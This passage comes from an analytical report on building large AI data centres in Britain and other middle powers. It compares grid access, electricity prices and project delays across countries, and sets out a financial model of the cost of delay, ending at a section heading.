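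Alexander compiled a separate dataset for Watershed Investigations, a journalism organisation, from trade directories, industry databases, government data and company websites. It ranks data centres by IT power and covers 154 operating sites. The government counts about 220 sites with roughly the same total capacity but has not published its list, so outsiders cannot compare the two.

The dataset contains nearly 20 GW of planned or announced projects. Companies already running data centres proposed only 5.3 GW of this. Estate agents, infrastructure companies and others without an operating business in the sector proposed the rest. This supports, from separate records, Ofgem's suspicion that much of the connection queue is speculative. Established operators can cancel too, as Microsoft and Nscale showed, so 5.3 GW is not a forecast of what will be built.

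Sites above 100 MW make up 73% of the 5.3 GW, compared with 7% of operating capacity. Computer Weekly found a similar concentration in an 8.1 GW pipeline to 2037, in which 18 sites account for 5.5 GW. Whether most of this capacity gets built therefore depends on a few decisions. If Elsham failed, the 8.1 GW pipeline would shrink by an eighth.

### Why projects stall

Two projects, Loughton and Stargate UK, are too few to give a failure rate, and they are not independent because the same developer announced both in the same month. Companies also choose which reasons to publish. These histories are better evidence of which obstacles can stop a project than of how often each one does.

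American projects fail too. In July 2026 Blackstone's data centre company, QTS, abandoned its Digital Gateway project in Virginia after years of planning and regulatory review, according to Reuters' *Blackstone’s QTS terminates Digital Gateway data center project in Virginia* (2026). But the United States has gigawatt sites operating and more under construction, so one cancellation matters less.

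Loughton is strong evidence that the grid can stop a British site. It had planning permission, a customer and a delivery date for its chips, but lost the customer after the date for its power supply moved. Savills' *UK Data Centre Building Capacity* (2026) calls power the "primary gatekeeper of growth", but adds that rising costs, scarce specialist labour and slow equipment deliveries also delay sites that have permission. Savills advises property developers, who have an interest in blaming the grid. No large British site has yet got far enough to show whether the network could deliver a gigawatt to one place.

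OpenAI gave two reasons, energy prices and regulation. Clark and colleagues cite research by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. But prices were already high when OpenAI announced the project in September 2025, so they cannot easily explain a change of mind seven months later unless OpenAI's finances had also changed. The listing better explains the timing.

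Planning has been less of an obstacle than might be expected. Loughton's local council approved the project after pressure from the government, and Elsham has permission. Glenigan, a construction analyst, counted 29 approved data centres due to start in 2026. East Havering has the clearest planning problem among these sites. The government's draft policy would let ministers decide on projects above 100 MW, with a presumption in favour of approval. The Scottish vote shows that opposition could still grow as the sites get larger.

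It is harder to judge whether demand is weak. The vacancy rate in British data centres fell from 27% in 2016 to 8% at the start of 2026, which suggests a shortage, and customers took up a record 217 MW in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, however, they took up only 19 MW while developers delivered 48 MW, according to Compare the Cloud's *UK Data Centre Vacancy Hits 8%* (2026). The article attributes the slowdown to a lack of supply, but a lack of customers would explain those two figures at least as well. One quarter is too short to tell, since take-up is uneven and 96 MW of the 2025 total came in the last three months of that year.

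Alexander reports that much of today's capacity is unused. This is compatible with the low vacancy rate, because a company may rent a hall and fill only some of its racks. NESO's figures are consistent with Alexander's report, as they imply that existing data centres draw about 36% of their connected capacity on average.

The vacancy rate is also a poor guide to AI sites, because 91% of the capacity it covers is in London and most of that serves ordinary business computing. Filling a single 500 MW growth zone would take more than two years at the whole country's record rate of take-up. British banks and ministries will not fill it, so its customers would have to be American cloud companies and AI developers. These companies can choose between countries, and their demand for British sites depends on when the power arrives and what it costs. Microsoft moved its purchases to other countries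 but kept buying from the same supplier. A large site that had an early, guaranteed connection and still found no tenant would be much better evidence of weak demand, whereas Loughton had a tenant until its connection date moved.

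## Country comparisons: other middle powers

No middle power was running a gigawatt AI site at the end of 2026. The largest site outside the United States in Epoch AI's autumn rankings was the Nusajaya campus in Johor, Malaysia, with 473 MW of IT power. Epoch AI later raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put it ahead of New Carlisle as the world's largest site. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) found that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appeared to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

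The announced plans are far bigger. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 GW of gigawatt-scale announcements across the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. Developers have built very little of this, and several of the projects announced in 2025 have since shrunk, been delayed or changed hands.

The rankings draw on a database of mostly American sites that, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, covers somewhere between 30% and 79% of the world's AI compute. It has probably not missed anything close to a gigawatt in a middle power, but it could easily have missed a 50 MW site, even one that is the country's largest.

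### France: surplus power and ready sites

France has more spare electricity than any other country in Europe. In 2024 it exported 89 TWh more than it imported, enough for about eight sites with 1 GW of IT power each, if each used the 10.5 TWh a year calculated for a British site. Most French electricity is nuclear, so it does not depend on the wind. The surplus shrinks in cold weather, because many homes have electric heating and demand rises by roughly 2.4 GW for every degree the temperature falls. It disappeared in 2022, when the state company EDF shut many of its reactors to check for corrosion and France became a net importer for the first time in more than forty years.

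Despite France's surplus power, setting up a data centre there took five years or more because of red tape and slow grid connections, according to a February 2025 policy paper (geopolitique.eu, 2025). That month the government published a list of 35 sites suitable for AI data centres, and EDF offered four sites of its own with a combined 2 GW of grid capacity. Developers could then choose sites where the state had already reviewed the land and the network.

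The site at Béthune, near Lille, is the best evidence of how much time an existing grid connection can save, although it was found privately. Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, is installing 240 MW of AI computing there in three phases. Its development partner, Azur, chose an existing building that already had a working grid connection. According to Inflect, which took part in the deal, the project needed only one permit, for outdoor cooling equipment, which took five weeks. The first phase was ready less than eight months after Nebius committed.

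Accounts of the opening date conflict. Inflect lists the first phase as operating from July, while Mestayer (2026), in *Nebius lève encore 250 millions d’euros pour son data center*, wrote in late October that Nebius planned to open the site at the end of 2026. Inflect also says customers usually get two months of early access, so the July date may refer to the first machines rather than a full opening. Either date would be several years before the Loughton site in Essex is due to get grid power, in the 2030s.

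The cost estimates for Béthune also differ because they measure different things. Reuters' Sterling cites $10 million to $14 million per MW for development and construction, or $2.4 billion to $3.4 billion in total. Mestayer reports a total investment of €8 billion, or about $39 million per MW. Epoch's cost model, which includes the chips, gives $38 million per MW of IT power, so Mestayer's figure almost certainly includes them too.

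Budgets per MW also suggest whether the bigger French plans include chips. The AI campus at Fouju, south-east of Paris, has a budget of €50 billion for a planned 1.4 GW, or about €36 million per MW, which is enough to fill the buildings with chips. Data4's campus at Escaudain, in the north, has a budget of €5 billion for 700 MW, according to Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*. That is about €7 million per MW, which covers buildings and power equipment but not chips, so tenants would have to supply their own.

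Fouju is the French project closest to frontier size. Its backers are the Emirati fund MGX, the French state investment bank, Nvidia and the French AI developer Mistral. In May 2025 they announced plans to start building in the second half of 2026 and open in 2028. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* reports that in June 2026 they were still holding information meetings for residents, and that the regional environment authority had called the project's scale "extraordinary". If the campus opened at full size in 2028, it would be somewhat larger than today's biggest site but well short of Fairwater's planned 2.3 GW of IT power.

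Google may build on a similar scale. One of its subsidiaries has applied for a 1.2 GW grid connection near Châteauroux in central France, and the grid operator, RTE, has proposed a €67 million connection, according to ServerNews' *Google хочет построить собственный 1,2-ГВт ЦОД близ французского Шатору* (2026). That is about €56,000 per MW, or roughly 0.5% of the buildings' estimated cost at Ofgem's British average. The price probably covers only the link to the nearest strong point on the network. Even so, a price this low implies that RTE does not expect to charge Google for hundreds of kilometres of new line. The reports are second-hand, and Google has not committed to the project.

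Local opposition is growing as the plans get larger. The association Data for Good estimates that a planned 400 MW site at Gauriaguet, north of Bordeaux, would use as much electricity as 730,000 homes and as much water as 209,000 people (Loupia, 2026, *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest*). It also estimates that the site would account for 92% of data centre power in the south-west.

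France still has little AI compute in operation. Mistral's 44 MW site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, has 18,000 Nvidia GB200 chips running, according to NVIDIA. Each rack holds 72 chips and draws about 130 kW, so the chips need around 33 MW, which fits a 44 MW building once cooling is added. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, wants 200 MW across the continent by 2027, about a sixth of the power Colossus 2 already has.

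### The Nordic countries and Canada

Norway gets nearly all of its electricity from hydropower. Its reservoirs can hold about 87 TWh, and the 150 GWh shortfall that a gigawatt site in Britain would face in a calm week is less than 0.2% of that. But one such site would use about 8% of Norway's electricity, compared with 3.6% of Britain's, and Norway's net exports in 2024, about 18 TWh, would supply fewer than two such sites.

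The largest AI data centre confirmed as running in Norway belongs to CoreWeave, the American company also announced as the tenant in Lanarkshire. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* estimates its IT power at 42 MW. Construction had started by January 2024, and the data centre was running by July 2025, about 18 months later.

In *Introducing Stargate Norway*, OpenAI presented a larger campus near Narvik, in the far north, as its first data centre project in Europe. Data Center Map's *Stargate Norway* gives the original plan as 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, with 230 MW of capacity that could grow to 520 MW. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* describes what appears to be the same campus, now with Microsoft as the likely user and 92 MW of IT power expected in the last quarter of 2026. Nscale, the developer of Loughton, still seems to own the chips.

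Epoch expects Narvik to use newer chips that would give the site about 265,000 H100-equivalents. The 100,000 chips originally planned, at about two and a half H100s each, would have come to 250,000. If Epoch is right about the hardware, Norway will get roughly the computing it was promised from well under half the power, though for a different customer.

Sweden has more electricity to spare than Norway, with net exports of about 33 TWh in 2024. Most of the surplus is in the north, where hydropower stations are far from the cities and new steel plants are competing for the same power. Sweden has four price zones and Norway five, so electricity is usually cheaper where it is plentiful. This draws developers looking for cheap power north without any special subsidy. Epoch puts electricity for the Narvik campus at 4 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 10 cents elsewhere in Europe.

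Finland has no annual electricity surplus, and a 1 GW site would use about 13% of its electricity. Google is responding by contracting directly for nuclear power. FW.MEDIA's *En Finlande, GOOGLE sécurise le nucléaire qui alimentera son développement dans l’IA* (2026) reports that the company also plans to invest at least €13 billion in its Finnish infrastructure in 2027 and 2028. That would buy roughly 400 MW of AI capacity under Epoch's cost model if Google spent all of it on AI sites. A contract with existing reactors gives Google certainty about price and supply but adds no firm power to the Nordic system, so other users must find theirs elsewhere.

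Canada's large rivers, cheap gas and cold climate suit data centres, but its provinces run their own electricity systems, and the two most attractive to developers have limited new demand. Alberta's system operator announced in June 2025 that it would connect no more than 1,200 MW of large new loads up to 2028, when developers had requested more than 16,000 MW. One site the size of New Carlisle, including its cooling, would have taken the whole allowance. Developers in Alberta can still avoid the limit by building their own gas plants, but they would have to wait for turbines.

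Québec's public utility once advertised its surplus hydropower to data centres, but since 2023 the province has required ministerial approval for any new load of 5 MW or more. In the first round of decisions, ministers divided 956 MW among 11 projects and favoured industry that cut emissions or created jobs. Europe 2031 lists Canadian AI announcements of 2.4 GW and 1.2 GW. Each would need either a dedicated power station or more power from a provincial government than Québec gave all 11 projects combined.

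### The Gulf: capital and quick decisions

The UAE's project is the most ambitious outside the United States and China. In May 2025 the UAE and US presidents unveiled plans for a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. According to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Presidents attend unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by the UAE president's brother, leads the project. The first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster for OpenAI.

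None of the campus was running in early December 2026. Workers began clearing land in June 2025, and 18 months later Khazna, G42's data centre company, announced that construction had finished on two buildings with a combined 200 MW of computing capacity. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the buildings were entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal operation. At 200 MW, the campus would have about a sixth of the IT power of Colossus 2.

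The full gigawatt will probably come later than forecast. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives a median date of January 2028, assuming that eight more buildings would go up at about the same time as the first two or soon after. But Epoch's latest satellite image, from November 2025, showed no clear sign of more buildings, and a year later Khazna announced that contractors were only starting to mobilise for the next phase. If those buildings also take 18 months, the full gigawatt will arrive in mid-2028 at the earliest.

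Even in the UAE, Khazna's 100 MW AI data centre in Ajman, a smaller emirate, is more than a year late. The company was about to deliver it in December, according to *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026). Six people told Reuters in September that the government was also revising its plan for a single 5 GW AI campus because of the war with Iran, and four of them expected a network of sites across the country to replace it (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

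Power will limit the later phases more than the first. The UAE used 173 TWh in 2025, an average of almost 20 GW, so a 5 GW load running constantly would add a quarter. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives the same proportion for the full campus. The grid gets about 68% of its electricity from gas and 23% from nuclear (Syed, Silaghi and colleagues, 2026, *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*), so almost all of its supply is firm. Demand peaks in summer, when temperatures can reach 50°C and the data centre's own cooling needs the most electricity, while many gas plants are little used in winter.

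The UAE is building more power stations. Sustainability ME News' *TAQA, EWEC Reach Financial Close on 1 GW Al Dhafra Power Plant* describes a gas plant that will supply data centres and cost about 3.6 billion dirhams ($1 billion). The plant would cover most of Stargate UAE's first gigawatt but not the cooling, and the remaining 4 GW would need several more plants of this size.

Forecasts of data-centre demand are lower than the campus plans imply. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the country's data centres used about 3 TWh in 2025 and will use just over 6 TWh in 2030. The extra 3 TWh equals about 350 MW of continuous demand, so Wood Mackenzie seems to expect much less than a gigawatt of new AI computing by 2030. The guide adds that demand under more optimistic assumptions would require extra gas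 turbines.

Saudi Arabia is further behind. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reported in September that Humain, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, and the developer DataVolt had started work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea. Syed and colleagues put Humain's purchases at 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which would need about 35 MW, less than the first stage at Loughton.

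### Countries with congested grids

Germany's main problem is transmission. Its wind farms are in the north, much of its industry is in the south, and the lines between them are years behind schedule. Phillips-Robins and colleagues call the grid one of Europe's most congested and report that some developers are turning to Belgium to avoid the backlog. Germany also closed its last three nuclear reactors in April 2023, so it has less firm power than it did when the AI boom began.

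One way around grid constraints is to build on former power station sites. In November 2025, Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, announced an €11 billion data centre on a former coal power station site at Lübbenau in Brandenburg. The region still has the high-capacity power lines built for the station. The data centre has a planned connection of 200 MW, and its first stage is due at the end of 2027. It would also be German-owned. Europe 2031 suggests that former industrial sites in Germany and Poland could provide connections of a gigawatt or more. Germany's best-known AI machine in operation, the publicly owned Jupiter supercomputer at Jülich, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

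The Netherlands has rationed both land and grid capacity. In 2022 the government limited data centres of 70 MW or more on large plots to two areas in the north. Thousands of other businesses are also waiting for grid connections, so moving a data centre ahead of them is politically difficult.

Ireland went furthest in restricting new data centre connections, but now allows them under conditions. Data centres used 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024, and the grid operator had in practice stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. In December 2025 the regulator reopened connections to developers who provide enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match the full capacity they request. Developers must also meet at least 80% of their yearly consumption from new renewable projects in Ireland.

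Under Ireland's rules, a gigawatt site would come with its own power station. This solves the problem of a winter shortage, because the developer adds as much firm capacity as the site uses. But the project would depend on gas turbines, which are in short supply. The site would also use the equivalent of about a third of Ireland's present electricity, so the policy suits sites of 50 or 100 MW much better. In Denmark, which is moving data centres to the back of its grid connection queue, a gigawatt site would use more than a quarter of present consumption.

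South Korea cannot fully use some of its power stations. Large nuclear and coal plants are on the east coast, while about half the population lives around Seoul. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a transmission line between the two was due in 2019 and is now eight years late, and more than half of the country's power upgrade projects have been delayed in recent years. In June 2026 they listed South Korea among the American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation. One announced project is 3 GW, but the easiest to verify of those under construction is a site of about 100 MW in Ulsan, where SK Group and Amazon broke ground in August 2025 and expect to finish in 2029.

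Japan has a similar split between where power is available and where operators want to build data centres, most of which are around Tokyo and Osaka. The split is worse because the east and west of the country run at different frequencies and can exchange only a few gigawatts. Japan has an unusual reserve of firm power in the reactors that have stood idle since the Fukushima accident of 2011. Each restart adds roughly a gigawatt using existing power lines, and Tokyo's utility restarted its first idle reactor in January 2026. Companies have looked for old factories to use as AI sites. In 2025 SoftBank bought part of Sharp's former television-panel plant at Sakai, near Osaka, for a data centre of about 150 MW.

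### India and Australia

India has the space and the market for very large sites, and Europe 2031 lists announcements of 3 GW, 1 GW and 1 GW. India's record on delivery is mixed. Interstate power lines typically take 30 to 36 months, and land disputes often add years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that the American company Colt took six years after buying land in Mumbai to open a 100 MW data centre. By comparison, the first phase of OpenAI's Abilene site took 13 months.

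India's public programme spreads 34,381 chips across 14 cloud providers, according to Syed and colleagues. At their figure of 10.2 kW per eight-chip server, the programme draws about 44 MW, or an average of 3 MW per provider. Researchers and start-ups can rent the chips, but nobody could train a frontier model on them.

Australia has gone from almost nothing to one mid-sized site during 2026. In June, Phillips-Robins and colleagues put it in the same group as South Korea. By August, the Australian company Firmus was probably running 18,400 Nvidia chips in Melbourne on 41 MW, according to Epoch's data as republished by Globaia (2026). Epoch's analysts estimated the date from cooling equipment that still looked unfinished in May. Firmus is also building in Tasmania, which runs largely on hydropower.

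### What the faster countries have in common

The table lists the countries with at least one identifiable AI project. Power figures are as reported, and some cover only the computers while others include cooling.

| Country | Spare firm power | How a large site gets connected | Largest AI capacity running | Largest site under way or planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | large nuclear surplus, smaller in cold spells | state list of ready sites | Mistral, 44 MW site; Béthune opening in stages (2026) | Fouju, 1.4 GW, MGX and partners; in consultation (June 2026) |
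| Norway | hydropower, but a small system | ordinary queue; cheap power in the north | CoreWeave, 42 MW (since July 2025) | Narvik, 92 MW, Nscale; due end of 2026 |
| Canada | hydropower and gas, limited by province | caps and ministerial approval | no large site reported | 2.4 GW announced |
| UAE | gas and nuclear, tightest in summer | state directs its own utilities | 200 MW in commissioning (December 2026) | Stargate UAE, 1 GW, G42 |
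| Saudi Arabia | gas and oil | state-backed developer | 18,000 chips bought | Oxagon, first 100 MW of 1.5 GW, Humain and DataVolt (September 2026) |
| Germany | little since the nuclear closures | congested queue; old industrial sites | Jupiter, about 24,000 chips (2025) | Lübbenau, 200 MW, Schwarz Group; due from 2027 |
| South Korea | stranded on the east coast | delayed lines | none known (June 2026) | Ulsan, about 100 MW, SK and Amazon; due 2029 |
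| Japan | idle reactors, returning slowly | queues near Tokyo; old factories | not reported | Sakai, about 150 MW, SoftBank (bought 2025) |
| India | limited; mostly coal | slow lines and land disputes | 34,381 chips across 14 providers | 3 GW announced |
| Australia | varies by state | varies by state | Firmus, 41 MW (August 2026) | Firmus, Tasmania |

Spare power alone is a poor predictor of how quickly data centres get built. Canada and Sweden have plenty of it but no site near the frontier. France had a surplus for years, yet data centres there took five years to set up. Access to a grid connection may explain speed better, because the quick projects started with one that already existed or that someone had the authority to provide. Nebius found a live connection at Béthune, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute the UAE's speed to officials who can tell state-owned utilities to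 put AI sites first.

Malaysia is a good test case because it lacks most of the usual advantages, such as France's reactors or the UAE's money, and its grid runs mainly on coal and gas. Yet DayOne, a Singapore company that grew out of the Chinese operator GDS, has built the largest AI campus outside the United States in Epoch's autumn ranking. The campus is in Johor, which had only about 10 MW of data centres in 2021.

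Two things help explain how quickly Malaysia has added data centres. Singapore, just across the strait, stopped approving new ones in 2019 and kept the pause for about three years, which sent customers over the border. Malaysia's national utility also had spare generating capacity, and in 2023 it opened a special route for data centres, promising to cut connection times from about three years to one. Malaysia therefore fits the explanation for speed, but it also shows that customers have to be waiting, a condition that is not visible in the Gulf and French cases. Its advantage may not last, since Johor has begun refusing the most water-intensive projects.

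The Norwegian projects suggest that grid access does not explain every delay. Nscale's sites had hydropower nearby and American customers, yet one ran six months late and the other changed its user. Ajman was delayed by more than a year, even though its government can direct the utilities. Contractors, chip deliveries and customers' plans still cause delays once power is available, but so far these have lasted months or a year or so, while a missing transmission line can add many years.

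Size is also a limit. Outside Malaysia, no fast project has delivered, or is about to deliver, more than 240 MW. The domestically owned sites are smaller still, with Mistral at 44 MW and Firmus at 41 MW. No middle power has yet shown that it can connect a gigawatt to one site quickly, so the French and Emirati campuses due around 2028 will be the first tests at that scale.

### What Britain could copy

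The easiest practice to copy is to find a grid connection first and then a data centre to use it. Britain's last coal power station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, had about 2 GW of capacity when it closed in September 2024, and other coal stations shut in the decade before. Their substations were built to send power out, so engineers would have to check that the surrounding network can bring as much in on a winter evening without the old station generating. Battery and solar developers may also hold rights to the connection capacity. The government's new powers to change connection agreements would help with those rights, but not with the network's physical limits.

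A Béthune-style conversion would be quicker and smaller. British data centres leave much of their connected capacity unused, so some owners could probably offer an AI tenant a live connection. Old factories with heavy electrical equipment are another possibility. Such sites might host 50 to 250 MW each, enough for inference and research or for part of a training run split across several locations.

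France's list of sites resembles Britain's AI Growth Zones, but EDF and the French state put forward land where they already knew how much grid capacity was available. The British zones have size targets, but Lanarkshire's power source is still in dispute. Publishing a connection date and a firm capacity for each zone, and dropping zones that cannot offer both, would cost the government little and give customers the information they most need.

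Ireland's rule would also be simple to adopt for the largest sites. It would protect British households from a winter shortage, and developers who could not afford a power station would leave the grid queue. However, it would require more gas generation when turbines are scarce, and it would conflict with the government's clean power target. A milder version could accept batteries combined with an enforceable promise to shut down during a week with little wind.

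Britain has rejected Nordic-style zonal electricity pricing. Its discounts for growth zones in Scotland and the north of England have a similar effect, but only for a few customers.

Other advantages are out of reach for at least a decade. Britain cannot have a nuclear surplus like France's before Sizewell C opens, or reservoirs like Norway's at all. It could instruct Great British Grid to put AI sites first, as Abu Dhabi does with its utilities, but planning law, the regulator and other customers in the queue would all slow the connections, and many voters would support those delays.

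## Investment models: the cost of delay

A late start costs a developer money even if the site eventually opens. In a June 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated this cost with a financial model of a hypothetical 100 MW AI data centre in each of ten countries, including Britain, France, the UAE and the United States. In the model, the date when the chips start running affects the site's value more than electricity prices, taxes or building costs do.

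### How the model works

In the model, a hyperscaler pays for a hypothetical site with its own cash and fills it with Nvidia GB200 chips. The model subtracts the costs of chips, construction, cooling, electricity, staff and taxes from what the chips could earn over twelve years. Each chip rents for $10 an hour at first, and for less each year as newer chips come out. Customers pay for 70% of the hours, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. The model values the business after twelve years at eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.

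The model discounts future sums by 6% a year after inflation, roughly the cost of capital for the largest technology companies. At that rate, an American site is worth about $10 billion. Chips earn the same rent everywhere in the model, so countries differ only in costs, taxes and building times. Actual cloud prices in most of the ten countries were within 10% of each other, but South Korea's were 23% higher, so the model may undervalue sites there.

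Estimating building times took the most judgement. Building time runs from the date a developer announces a project, or from the start of construction if there is no announcement date, until the first chips run. In the model, every site then takes another year to fill. The model runs twice for each country, once with gas turbines or engines on site until the grid connection arrives and once with the site waiting for the grid, and averages the results.

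The American times come from 20 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Those with on-site power took an average of 13 months and those relying on the grid took 25. Phillips-Robins and colleagues raised these figures to 18 and 30, because queues have lengthened and Epoch may have picked unusually fast projects. The evidence for other countries is thinner, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues have only moderate-to-low confidence in these estimates. The Indian figure of 39 months for a grid connection, for example, rests mainly on two projects by one company.

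The times also leave out finding land and getting the first permits. Developers usually announce a project only once they have a permit, so a British developer could spend years in the connection queue before the modelled period begins.

### What a year is worth

At a discount rate of 6%, income that arrives a year late is worth 1/1.06 of its original value, a loss of 5.7%. If a site's whole life moves back by a year, the present value of all its income and costs falls by the same share, so a site worth $10 billion loses about $570 million. This is close to the full model's estimate of $550 million, or 5.5%. For a delay of *t* years, the share lost is 1 − 1/1.06<sup>*t*</sup>.

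The table applies this formula to the five building times that the paper states exactly. The last column shows the effect of time alone on a $10 billion site.

| Country | Months to first operation | Value compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | about $100 million more |
| United States | 24 | – |
| Britain | 34 | about $470 million less |
| South Korea | 40 | about $750 million less |
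| Germany | 42 | about $840 million less |

A full site would earn nearly $200 million a month at first, or over $2 billion in a year. The modeled loss from a year's delay is much smaller because the owner also buys the chips a year later and still gets twelve years of income. The loss is greater if the chips have already arrived. At Epoch's $38 million per MW, a 100 MW site costs $3.8 billion, about 80% of which is IT equipment. A year in a warehouse would use up a quarter of the equipment's four-year life, worth about $760 million. The investment model also leaves out what an AI developer gains by training its next system sooner.

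Smaller companies lose more from delay because their capital costs more. If two percentage points of the 10.95% cost of capital that British developers reported to Ofgem are inflation, a year's delay reduces a site's value by about 8%.

The model's other results for an American site are smaller:

| Change | Cost over the site's life |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $550 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
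| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on | $172 million |
| On-site turbines cost twice as much | $168 million |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | $60 million |

Land, labour and construction matter little because most of the money goes on chips, which cost about the same everywhere.

### How the rankings move

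The UAE ranks first, 3.5% ahead of the United States, with Finland, Canada and India close behind. A year's delay would drop the United States to fifth, and getting its sites running nine months sooner would put it first. India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. A 5% rise in rental income increases a site's value by 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's lead, so the exact order is less reliable than the finding that a few months can change it.

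The UAE's lead also depends on peace. The war with Iran began in February 2026, and in March Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times. In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target in a video. The site is near an air base that hosts American troops.

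Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled two versions of the war. In the shorter war, construction takes six months longer, building costs excluding computers rise by 10%, and insurance against war damage costs 0.5% of the capital invested each year. The UAE then falls 1.7% behind the United States. In the longer war, the delay is a year, building costs excluding computers rise by 20%, and insurance costs 1%. The UAE then drops to sixth place, 7.8% behind.

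Even the longer scenario may understate the cost of insurance. The same paper includes an estimate that war cover in the Gulf costs $5 million for every $100 million insured, nineteen times the earlier price. If that is a yearly premium, insuring a whole $3.8 billion site would cost $190 million a year, five times what the longer scenario assumes. An owner could insure only part of the site and bear the remaining risk.

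Physical protection looks more affordable. Emirati officials are considering missile interceptors, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. Non-computing costs are about a fifth of a site's total cost, so raising them by 20% would add only about $150 million to a $3.8 billion site.

Investors have not left so far. Combs (2026) reported in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* that speakers at a forum said major companies would not walk away from the Gulf. Contractors finished the first two buildings of Stargate UAE despite the war, but companies had already committed money to them, so decisions about the later phases will be a better test of whether investors will stay.

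### Testing the model

A 100 MW site is no longer large enough for frontier training. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a year's delay would cost a gigawatt site over $5 billion. A gigawatt site also tends to wait longer for a grid connection and is harder to run on its own generators in the meantime.

The British figure of 34 months depends heavily on those generators. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put grid connection times at about three years in Scotland and five or more elsewhere. If on-site power took 18 months in Britain, as in their American estimate, a grid connection would have to take about 50 months for the average to be 34. A site with a seven-year wait and no generators would open five years after its American rival and lose about a quarter of its value, or $2.5 billion.

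The result also depends on chip rents. In late November 2026, the newer B200 and B300 chips rented for an implied $9.52 and $10.85 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Both are close to the model's $10. The cheapest GB200 on GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* was $6.22, though a single listing is weak evidence of what large customers pay.

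Lower rents would reduce the cost of delay but not the electricity bill. By the model's ratio, a 12% fall in rental income would cut the site's value by about 20%, to $8 billion. A year's delay would then cost about $440 million, the same as doubling the price of electricity. If rents fell further, doubling the electricity price would cost more than a year's delay. At a rent of $6.22 an hour, a year's delay would cost about $200 million.

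### When the price of electricity decides

British companies pay far more for electricity than most of their rivals. The table combines 2023 prices for industrial users, including taxes, from AOL's *Britain paying highest electricity prices* with early June 2026 wholesale prices from Trading Economics.

| Country | Industrial price, 2023 | Wholesale price per MWh, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 25.85p per kWh | £103 (about €119) |
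| France | 17.84p | €57 |
| Germany | 17.71p | €102 |
| Italy | – | €143 |
| Spain | – | €58 |
| United States | 6.48p | – |

Newer figures show no improvement. PwC's *Powered up or priced out?* (2026) found British industrial prices 63% above those of other G7 countries in 2024. Ofgem's *State of the Market Energy Retail Highlights January 2026* (2026) put prices for medium-sized businesses 92% above the EU median. Turver's *High UK Electricity Prices Continue into 2025*, a blog post critical of the prices, quotes government data showing that large industrial users paid 25.33p in the first half of 2025, against a median of 11.25p in 14 EU countries.

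Electricity prices in the Nordic countries are at the low end of the European range. In the first half of 2026, businesses paid 9 euro cents per kWh in Finland and 12 in Sweden, against an EU average of 18, according to The Brussels Times' *EU electricity prices for businesses drop, but Nordic nations see sharp rises* (2026). Those prices are for customers using up to 2,000 MWh a year, which a 100 MW site would use in 20 hours. A data centre's contract price could therefore be quite different.

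Britain's electricity is expensive partly because gas plants set the wholesale price about 60% of the time, down from 97% in 2021, according to PwC. Britain also adds more of its network and policy costs to electricity bills than many of its neighbours do. These charges account for most of the price gap with Germany, where wholesale prices are close to Britain's. Compared with France, Britain's wholesale price is already higher before these charges are added.

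Price differences this large change the model's conclusion for Britain. In the model, doubling the American price costs a site $441 million, and the cost rises in proportion to the price. A site paying four times the American price would therefore lose about $1.3 billion, as much as it would lose from a delay of more than two years. That is nearly three times the cost of Britain's ten-month lag. The gap between British and French prices in 2023 would cost a site about $550 million, the same as a year's delay.

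At 25.33p per kWh, a 100 MW site running constantly would pay about £220 million a year for electricity, or roughly 12% of its opening revenue. In the model's American case, the share is under 5%. The Scottish growth-zone discount would cut the British bill by about a tenth.

OpenAI had a reasonable case for citing energy costs when it paused Stargate UK. The only site it named already housed data centres, so the first few thousand chips might not have needed a new grid connection. Electricity prices can decide where a company builds when power is already available or when several countries offer similar connection dates. Price matters more for inference, which can stay in one place for years and has to compete on cost. For a large new site facing a seven-year wait, the $2.5 billion cost of delay is about twice the cost of British electricity prices.

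### Generating power on site

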